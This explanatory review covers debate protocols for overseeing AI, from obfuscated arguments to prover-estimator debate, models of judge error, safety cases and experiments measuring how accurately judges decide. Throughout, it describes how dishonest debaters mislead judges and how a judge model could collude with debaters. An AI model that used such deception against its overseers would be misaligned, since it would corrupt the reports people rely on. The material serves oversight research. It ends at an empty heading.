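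Alice may not need such careful construction. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count something exactly over short ranges but can only estimate it over longer ones, except for one long range whose exact total they happen to know. If Alice adds eight to that total and spreads the excess evenly over the parts, Bob knows that her total is wrong but not which half to challenge. He has to choose at random, and each choice leaves behind about half of the remaining errors. After ten choices, the chance that the part he has reached still contains an error is below 1%. In the earlier debate about primes below 100, Bob could always follow the error because he knew the correct count for every part.

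### A different premise fails

The 2018 argument by Irving and colleagues assumed, among other things, that the opponent can find the false part of a wrong answer. Most of the worries in earlier sections were about the judge, but an obfuscated argument defeats debate even if the judge never makes a mistake. It contains a false claim, which may be simple enough for anyone to reject, but the opponent can't find it, so the debate ends at a true claim instead. The judge correctly accepts that claim, and the dishonest debater wins.

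Bob shouldn't win just by saying that one of Alice's 1,024 claims must be false, because Alice could say the same about any long argument of Bob's. The judge sees one debater defending a complicated argument and the other insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge can't always side with the defender without letting obfuscated arguments win, or always side with the critic without rejecting long arguments that are correct. The two kinds of argument differ only in that a check of one step always succeeds in a correct argument and almost always succeeds in an obfuscated one, so the judge would have to check a large share of the steps to tell them apart. If that much checking were feasible, the debate would be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

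Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can reliably check an argument only if the argument is small enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. The earlier argument that counts 66 of 99 papers in favour of an assumption is robust in this sense. In complexity theory terms, if debaters can do only feasible computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the problems for which somebody can write out a complete proof that a feasible computation can check using random numbers. Researchers believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem, or NEXP, the class for cross-examination. Both of those results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

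*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model. Splitting a problem into subproblems saves work only if the critic knows which answer to challenge. If at least one answer is wrong and neither debater knows which, the critic has to check them all.

### How often this would happen

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they published examples about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every claim.

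Length may not help a judge recognise such arguments, because honest arguments can also be long. When the researchers wrote out an honest argument for one physics question, they had about 30 claims before they had finished half of it. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano called probably unreasonable. So even when the honest debater reaches the right claim, it may not look like a simple falsehood.

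Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can do this. They had written some of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that a practised liar could probably produce more. She was pessimistic herself, but said other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced. A commenter asked if the researchers had tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, and was told they had not done so systematically.

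The team had prepared for a more systematic test. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception", and who believed that a dishonest strategy could win. They would face trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes to read the final round. To select attentive judges who knew little physics, the team required them to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Neither *Writeup* nor *Debate update* reports how often the honest side won.

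The evidence is weak, and it could overstate or understate how well dishonest arguments work. The honest debaters may have argued badly, for example by relying on one long chain of steps when they could have offered several independent reasons. But one of the replies to the commenters suggested that people may also be worse than AI systems at inventing arguments of this kind. Barnes and colleagues had already noted that even rules that defeated every human liar might fail against superhuman ones.

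### Replies to the problem

Barnes and Christiano gave an example that they didn't expect to fool anyone. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge to find them. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. She picks a suitable number X and says that no such factor is smaller than X and none is larger. Bob can prove her wrong with a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. But he can't say which of her two claims is false, because anyone who could reliably answer such questions could find the factors. Alice replies that Bob's proof must also contain a mistake that she can't find. However, Bob may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The judge would then count Alice's failure to find a mistake against her,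 but would not count Bob's failure to find the factors against him.

One commenter on *Debate update* proposed making this a general rule, so that whenever Bob suspects an obfuscated argument, he starts a debate about whether it is one. The person who replied called this the obvious next step but doubted that Bob could always win that debate. Bob may be suspicious because he has solved many physics problems and Alice's approach feels messy to him. He may be right, but he can't break that feeling down into steps that a layperson can check. The same commenter wondered whether the problem was peculiar to physics, which can't be determined from the team's experiments.

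Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's. Bob could point to a passage he thinks is unsupported, and Alice would have to quote the sentences that support it. The reply agreed that this works and said debates would probably run this way in practice. But this format restricts debate to arguments short enough to write down, while the original hope was to verify much larger ones.

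A third objection was that most bad arguments are nothing like obfuscated arguments. The commenter argued that people with opposed worldviews disagree about many things at once, and each mistaken belief protects the others, so comparing arguments step by step will not resolve their disagreement. This is an objection to debate more than to the existence of obfuscated arguments. It again places the difficulty with the judge, who may hold such a worldview and reject a correct refutation at every step.

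Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*. He found the problem challenging but wasn't sure it would matter in practice. He thought techniques for making AI systems robust might help. He also noted that the problem affects amplification, because a model may split a question into parts that it can't answer.

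Barnes and Christiano turned to knowledge that debaters can't easily justify in steps. In their proposal, imitative generalisation, an AI system searches for written guidance that people find plausible and that helps them label known examples correctly. Barnes gave Filan the example of dog breeds. If every husky in the training photographs stands in snow, a model may learn to call any dog in snow a husky. People who read the rule "a husky is a picture with snow in it" would find it implausible and prefer one about fur and ears. Barnes said the researchers had no version they expected to work in practice.

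*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests instead letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. He gives her a related problem that he has built around a solution he already knows. For RSA-2048, he could multiply two large primes and ask Alice for the factors. If she can't find them, the judge has little reason to trust her when she says that RSA-2048 has no factors below X. Bob can construct a suitable problem only in some cases. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different protocol, which rejects an argument if small changes in the probabilities of its parts would overturn it.

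## 2020 to 2026: How much judge error a debate protocol can survive

In 2020, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, asked what rule the judge of a debate should follow. He argued that a judge who sincerely picks whichever side seems more likely to be right might teach the debaters nothing useful.

### A judge who says what seems true

Suppose people can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is the sum of a long list. The debaters are supposed to split the list into halves, state a sum for each half and challenge each other's figures. Early in training their figures are often wrong, so a sincere judge has no reason to prefer a debater who offers two half-sums to one who offers none. The debaters therefore get no reward for splitting the list and don't learn to do it. Late in training, the judge knows that Alice, who answers first, is usually right, and believes her whether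 or not she justifies her answer. Even if Bob catches her in a lie about some detail, the judge may reasonably think her total is still more likely to be right than his.

Christiano replied that if nobody challenges a statement, the judge should instead assume that its author could have defended it for the rest of the debate. A debater who justifies an answer then beats one who doesn't. Christiano accepted that this assumption is false early in training. The rule also requires judges to set aside their own opinions and decide by the rules, which OpenAI had simply assumed they would do in its experiments.

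A second post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020), considered judges who can be fooled. Demski assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has one too. The judge scores each statement in turn. If a statement seems to refute the previous one, its speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. For example, one debater suggests spending a found $100 bill on a kitten. The other objects that the kitten's owner may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first replies that a friend would take the kitten. If both debaters expect honest replies, neither gains by raising a bad objection, because the other would refute it at once.

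But true arguments may also have rebuttals that convince the judge without being correct, which Demski called pseudo-defeaters. If every argument has one, a debater can't tell whether honest statements are safer than dishonest ones. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but there may be many others, and training could reach any of them. With Demski's scores, exposing a lie is worthwhile only if the exposure is at least twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. Rohin Shah objected that if a liar can always find another convincing reply, no scoring rule will help, because the judge can't tell honest from dishonest play. Demski largely conceded this but kept a weaker hope that convincing lies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

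Debate therefore needs some limit on how often the judge accepts a falsehood. Later protocols have more precise limits and differ in the kinds of error they allow.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023, in which the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited power. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. This rules out obfuscated arguments, because Bob can find a false step by working through every step himself.

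The researchers model human judgement as an oracle, which answers any question in a single step but whose workings nobody can inspect. Because people disagree, the oracle's answers are random, as if each question went to a person chosen at random. In their example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and is told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When she leaves one out, she has to estimate what share of people would call it flawed, say three quarters. Bob can accept this or stop the debate. If he stops it, a sample of people rate the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her estimate.

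This handles disagreement well, but it makes the raters' opinion the standard of truth. If three quarters of raters would call a sound study flawed because they dislike its conclusion, Alice wins by predicting that they will. The protocol forces the debaters to report human judgement accurately, so the answer will include any systematic error in that judgement.

The protocol tolerates small random errors if the final answer isn't too sensitive to single judgements. Specifically, changing the probability of each judgement by at most a small amount δ must change the probability of the final answer by less than *K* times δ. For an average over many people's answers, *K* is about 1. If the question is whether an odd or even number of people would say yes, *K* is very large, because one changed answer reverses the result.

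The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the argument. With that many judgements, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability. The number can still be impractical. With *K* = 1, the figures in the paper's proof imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely give the smallest number that would work, so a real system might need far fewer.

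### Making Alice find the mistake

Writing out the whole argument loses much of debate's appeal, which was that one path could represent an enormous tree of arguments. Prover-estimator debate returns to a single path but changes who has to find the mistake.

1. Bob, the estimator, states how likely he thinks Alice's claim is to be true.
2. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
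4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debaters repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, a person judges the claim that is left.

Alice earns points when either Bob's new probabilities or the person's verdict contradicts Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named. She loses points if she names the wrong direction. The number of points at stake increases every round.

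Suppose Alice's argument has four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to find the false one. Now he can say that each subclaim has a 75% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so the argument fails. If Alice says that his probability for one subclaim is too low, and a person judges that subclaim, she gains 0.25 points in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew where her own mistake was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that needs a comparable amount of computation and gives probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth.

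If Alice is honest and Bob lies, he eventually gets caught. If he calls her true claim unlikely but gives sensible probabilities for the evidence, his probabilities are inconsistent. If he also lies about the evidence, Alice traces the lie through successive levels of evidence until a person judges it. Because the stakes rise along the way, she gains more at that point than she lost in all the earlier steps.

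Bob escapes this if he can spread one large lie over many small ones. Suppose Alice's true claim depends on all 50 of its steps. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 98% chance of being right. He has denied her claim completely, but he is only two percentage points off on each step, so Alice can win almost nothing by challenging him.

Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probability of each subclaim can change the result with probability at most *ρε*. For the argument with 50 necessary steps, *ρ* is 50. In the earlier example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support an assumption, and 66 of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on 17 of the 66, which requires an error of about 26 percentage points on at least one paper. *ρ* is therefore only about 4. If just 50 of the 99 papers supported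 the assumption, *ρ* would be 50 again.

Whether training is feasible depends largely on *ρ*. With *d* levels of subclaims, it takes roughly *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> debates before the rewards clearly show that honesty is the better strategy. With five levels, this is about 1,000 debates if *ρ* is 4 but more than 300 million if *ρ* is 50. If the argument has 50 necessary steps at each level, a *ρ* of 50 is no better than letting Bob pick steps at random. Alice also can't list many subclaims at once, because each additional one multiplies the theorem's bound on Bob's computation by more than eight. For an argument that listed all 99 papers together, the bound would be far too large to be practical.

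The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and all three are authors of the July 2026 version. Under the corrected theorem, an honest Bob can keep a lying Alice's reward low on average over many questions, even if her arguments are unstable, but a particular verdict can still be wrong. The protocol also rejects a true answer if it has only unstable arguments.

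Beth Barnes, who had led the work on obfuscated arguments, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the original difficulty was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't solve it. She read the 2025 stability condition as excluding every argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs each of its steps. She also suspected that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her and hoped for more experiments with people.

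Brown-Cohen and Irving expect debaters to make arguments stable by using independent evidence. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But someone has to decide whether the pieces are independent, and they ask whether a human judge could do this for even three. Ten newspaper reports based on the same press release may look like ten independent pieces of evidence. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing protocols, including debate, may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

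Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could phrase them to suit this bias. If Bob gives the true probabilities, he loses when a person makes the final judgement. If he predicts the biased judgements instead, his probabilities may contradict each other, and Alice can attack the contradiction. Irving replied that such a bias is a problem even before the protocol is involved. Debate is a shortcut for a huge computation in which people would judge every branch, and if people are systematically wrong, that full computation may be unsafe too. As an example, he said that many organisations plan to use methods like debate to automate safety research, and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

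### When the whole verdict depends on one check

Later theory reduced how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines a debate's query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly. For a computation of *s* steps, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, which is 23 bits for a million steps.

The number of bits the judge reads can't fall much further. If the answer depends on every one of the *n* bits of the question, a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge pick bits at random and make occasional errors lowers this minimum by at most three. If the judge may also use a fixed table of advice for each question length, efficient debates can decide exactly the problems for which the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*.

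The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers list debates that draw on human values as an open problem. Using few queries saves human time, but it also leaves the judge little chance to notice a mistake. If Alice knows one step that the judge would misread, she can put her false value there, and the 999,999 correct steps around it don't help Bob.

### Errors of known number in unknown places

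In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from May 2025, Irving asks whether a protocol can survive such an Alice. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The wrong answers need not be random, and may all concern one subject or favour the same side.

Alice tries to convince the judge of a statement, and Bob tries to refute it. Under the new rule, Bob chooses a test before the debate that picks out the questions on which he doesn't trust people's answers. The test may pick out at most a fraction *ε* of all possible questions. Whenever a person answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

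Suppose Alice's false case relies on human mistakes. If people are wrong on no more than a fraction *ε* of questions, Bob can choose a test that picks out exactly those questions and correct the answers, without having to persuade the judge to give up the mistakes. In the holiday example, no evidence would change the traveller's mind about how fast passport offices work, so Bob could reject the traveller's answers to questions about that.

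This protection also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because a dishonest Bob can use the same rule to replace correct answers. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds after errors in any fraction *ε* of the answers. This condition resembles stability, except that Bob can concentrate all the errors in one place.

Wei Dai, who had doubted human judges in 2018, gave an example in which this makes the protocol almost useless. In it, the human judge is replaced by an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. Bob can reject every answer about that program, because questions about it are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Debates about the real world could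 have the same problem. All possible questions about one drug make up far less than 1% of the questions people answer, so with *ε* at 1%, Bob could overrule every human judgement about it. Irving replied about how to choose *ε* but didn't address this example.

Choosing *ε* is hard. Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure it, since many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving suggested two ways. For some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, which developers can use to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving said this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate at which the system stays useful, but people's actual error rate might be higher.

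A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and these mistakes may be close to random. When somebody manipulates or flatters them, their mistakes are biased in a predictable direction. A fraction *ε* measured on rested volunteers could therefore be too low for judges whom a debater is trying to mislead.

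### Which questions the fraction refers to

A bound on judge error such as "at most 1% of questions" has a definite meaning only if we specify how often each question occurs. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, which is the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which is the questions trained debaters put to them at the end of a debate.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people make few mistakes on familiar questions but are wrong half the time on a rare, confusing kind.

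| | Human error rate | Share of natural questions | Share of final claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 0.1% | 99.9% | 40% |
| Confusing questions | 50% | 0.1% | 60% |
| All questions | | 0.15% wrong | 30% wrong |

The error rate in this example rises two hundredfold because the debaters have learned that confusing questions win debates and steer towards them. People haven't become any worse at judging, so a study of how well they judge ordinary questions would not have detected this increase.

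If *ε* refers to natural questions, Bob's right to reject answers can still help, because only 0.1% of those questions are confusing and he can reject the answers to all of them. But the developers need to know the natural distribution, and there may be no good record of it. If *ε* refers to the induced distribution, the developers could collect the questions from the debates and ask experts to check a sample of people's answers. But the questions change whenever further training changes the debaters, so the developers would have to keep checking. In the example, Bob would also need the right to reject 30% of all answers, which would make it hard for an honest Alice to win any debate. With either distribution, as Irving points out, the limit on human errors remains an assumption.

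Bob also can't write his test down, because it has to give a verdict on every possible question. Irving solves this by adapting cross-examination. Before the debate starts, the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. To find out whether Bob rejects a question, it asks Cliff, who starts afresh each time and so can't adjust his answers to suit the debate. The system can also check that Cliff stays within the limit by showing him questions drawn from the chosen distribution. If he rejects none of 3,000, for instance, his true rejection rate is very probably below one in 1,000.

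But Cliff has to know before the debate which human answers will need correcting, even though the debate could take countless paths. Irving would have liked to build Cliff's test gradually during the debate, but he didn't know how, because the same question can reach the judge through different branches. He also wasn't confident about what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited. At best, Bob can then guard only against errors he can describe briefly enough to work with. If people's mistakes follow no pattern Bob can recognise, this rule won't help him.

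### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an isolated data centre. They divide the assumption about human input into two claims. C5.1 is that the human judgements used in training have limited systematic error compared with reality. C5.2 is that the model that imitates these judgements has limited systematic error compared with the humans. Both are necessary because people can judge only a small share of the training debates.

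For C5.1, the researchers propose trial debates on questions with known answers, such as those in mathematics. They raise three doubts about this evidence. Nobody knows how low the error has to be. Judges who do well in mathematics may do worse in fields where nobody can check the answers. Researchers can test judges in those fields for known biases, but the judges may also have biases that nobody has discovered.

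C5.2 could fail if the model that imitates human judges deliberately misrepresents them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The researchers would try to show that the model isn't capable of this. They doubt this argument would work for a very capable judge model, but a weaker model might imitate expert judgement badly.

Even perfect judgements of the final claims might not be enough. Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere, as in the debate about the iceberg. A person who sees only the final claim can't notice this. Cross-examination guards against it, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate does not. They hope somebody will combine the two.

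They also try to choose a setting where human errors do less harm. The agent's tasks exclude value judgements, and the company resets the data centre regularly, so one mistake has limited effects. Before anyone uses a research paper by the agent, the system debates it several times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This catches occasional errors, but not a flaw that exploits a mistake the judge always makes.

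Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, though they hope that moral and emotional biases matter less in AI research than elsewhere. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are more worried. They argue that many tasks in alignment research are "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria for success and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed, so research agents could produce a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment without intending to deceive. Irving is an author of both papers.

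### What a jury can and cannot correct

Voting among several judges works if they make different mistakes. To see how much it could help, suppose each of several groups of judges wrongly accepts 5% of false claims, independently of the other groups. As in the earlier calculation, a dishonest debater can choose among 81 false final claims and knows which ones would succeed. This calculation ignores rebuttals.

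| Who decides | False claims that get through | Dishonest debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 5% | 98% |
| Majority of three groups | 0.7% | 45% |
| Majority of five groups | 0.1% | 9% |
| Majority of seven groups | 0.02% | 2% |

Seven groups with ordinary error rates would make a good jury. But if all the groups also share mistakes on just 1% of false claims, the dishonest debater wins at least 56% of the time, however many groups vote. Adding judges who think alike achieves little, so a developer would do better to look for judges who make different mistakes, for instance because they have different training or come from different countries. A debater trained against such a jury would still have a reason to search for mistakes that all the judges share.

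In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five weaknesses of human supervision: bias, differing values, limited attention, difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise to check a claim. A varied jury would help with some of these more than others. It could reduce the effect of one person's bias and reveal that people hold different values, although a majority vote doesn't show that the minority is mistaken. It won't make up for missing expertise if no juror understands the subject. Voudouris and colleagues want the cognitive and social sciences to study these problems, because researchers have so far paid little attention to how people make the judgements that AI training relies on.

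### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

Some claims don't need a human judge. People or AI systems can write mathematical proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. This checker is close to the judge in the 2018 theorem, who is limited but never makes a mistake. It also solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, because nobody has to guess which step is false.

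In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than a person could check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the Lean language and its main mathematics library, reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had certified the proof as correct one day after its release, following several independent checks.

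Lean can't check whether the formal statement at the end of the proof is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians mean it, so people have to judge that, which is a much smaller task than checking the proof. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, a particular function of complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is one half. A mathematician can compare the formal version with this sentence, check how Lean's library defines the zeta function, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. Many mathematicians know these definitions well.

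Most people who want something proved don't have a statement that experts have studied for more than 160 years. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts lists and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof. The company forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. A debate could help here, because Bob only needs to show the judge the empty list. But if the requirement is that a program treat applicants fairly, the debaters may disagree about what "fairly" means, and no proof checker can settle that.

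Formalising one's own work raises a small version of this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their main theorem on doubly-efficient debate, but the protocol they formalised differs from the printed one in a few details, including the constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the formalised constants. The Lean proof covers the formalised protocol, so a reader has to decide whether the differences matter.

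By July 2026, Irving had left the UK AI Security Institute and helped to launch Resolution, an organisation that works on several approaches to aligning superhuman AI. In that month's version of the paper on prover-estimator debate, he and his co-authors suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for all mathematical subclaims and to use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step is wrong, which makes it too unstable for prover-estimator debate. The method is better suited to scientific conclusions, which often rest on many uncertain observations and can still hold without a few of them.

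The paper calls it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two classes. A long legal or strategic argument may depend on every one of its steps, none of which anyone can formalise. Lean can't check such an argument, and prover-estimator debate would reject it even if it were true.

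## 2022 to 2026: How accurately people judge debates

Anyone who designs a debate protocol for imperfect judges has to assume some limit on human error. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often people pick the wrong side in debates. OpenAI's team did not report this figure for its debates about physics puzzles. The judges in the newer experiments nearly always chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. After a debate, they were right about 52% to 88% of the time, depending on the experiment. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in what the judges could check and what they already believed.

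### When the judge can open the text

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates in which each side makes one statement. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, using at most 500 characters plus as many as three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

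The 194 judges could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds to read it. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments. The ranges in the table cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer.

| What judges saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Story only | 63–70% |
| Story and quotations | 72–74% |
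| Story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% |

The quotations helped judges, but the arguments didn't help them any further. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, whether that answer was right or wrong. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they distrusted the arguments and had decided to ignore them.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not refute them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. Judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. With arguments and rebuttals, 72% of verdicts were correct and 21% were wrong, compared with 75% and 17.5% when judges saw only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically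 significant, and it shrank when the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless judges were at least 75% sure.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain these results, since two readers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average. But both experiments are weak tests of debate, because a judge who can search the story hardly needs the debaters. The experiments also raised the possibility that judges benefit from well-chosen evidence but not from arguments about it.

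### When the debaters control what the judge sees

In Michael and colleagues' debates about short stories, the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so judges usually started with almost no opinion. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. If debate had no advantage, a difference this large would appear about 4% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

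Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story and the average consultancy 5.8%. Debate's advantage therefore can't come from showing the judge more evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains some credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone expert has to support everything with quotations. Even with more quotations, lone experts who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

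Debate had no advantage when an AI model, GPT-4, replaced the human experts. Judges were right after 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued alone for a right one. An opponent can add little if the judge already recognizes that the answer is wrong.

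In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better arguments from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each statement, and a second copy picked the one it rated most persuasive. Each debater made three statements of up to 150 words, again about stories the judge couldn't read. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers.

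Some of these judges could question the debaters after every round, while others read a finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever seems most uncertain. But questions can also help a dishonest debater, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the two effects cancelled out or were both small.

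Both experiments used unusually well-prepared judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, the same 19 people served as debaters and judges, and they learned the correct answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 judges, choosing those who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well. The dishonest debaters, however, may have been weaker than future AI systems. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies. Khan and colleagues note that developers had trained their models in ways that encourage honesty, so the results may not carry over to deceptive models.

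### What a verified quotation settles

In both of these experiments, software verified quotations for the judge. Michael and colleagues let debaters use up to 250 of the 750 characters in a statement for certified quotations, which the judge saw highlighted in yellow. Khan and colleagues used a program that marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations.

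If the debaters disagree about whether a character said something, one of them can settle it by quoting the line, much as Alice could settle the dispute about the cat by revealing a pixel. A judge is very unlikely to get such a final claim wrong. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with this kind of verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who has never seen the story couldn't tell.

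However, a verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story. In an example from the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship has captured several people, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same passage, in which the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, who typically want their captives unharmed.

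The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, so a judge who can't read the story has to infer it from the opponent's failure to quote a mention of them. That inference is reliable only if the opponent has searched the story carefully.

Michael and colleagues sorted the mistaken verdicts in their human debates by cause. The percentages imply that there were 24 of them, so each verdict accounts for about four points, and one verdict could have several causes. Apart from missed evidence and judges who stopped too early, the main causes were these:

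| What went wrong | Share of mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge | 29% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |
| The question was faulty | 13% |
| The honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% |
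| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% |
| The answer depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% |

In these cases, the judges misunderstood the quotations or never saw the right ones; none of the mistakes came from a dispute about whether a quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues also read the mistaken verdicts in their experiment and found that the most common cause was a weak case by the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Stronger honest debaters should make fewer such mistakes, but they may help less with the 38% of cases in which the honest debater had argued clearly and the judge didn't take the argument in.

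### Judges who already have an opinion

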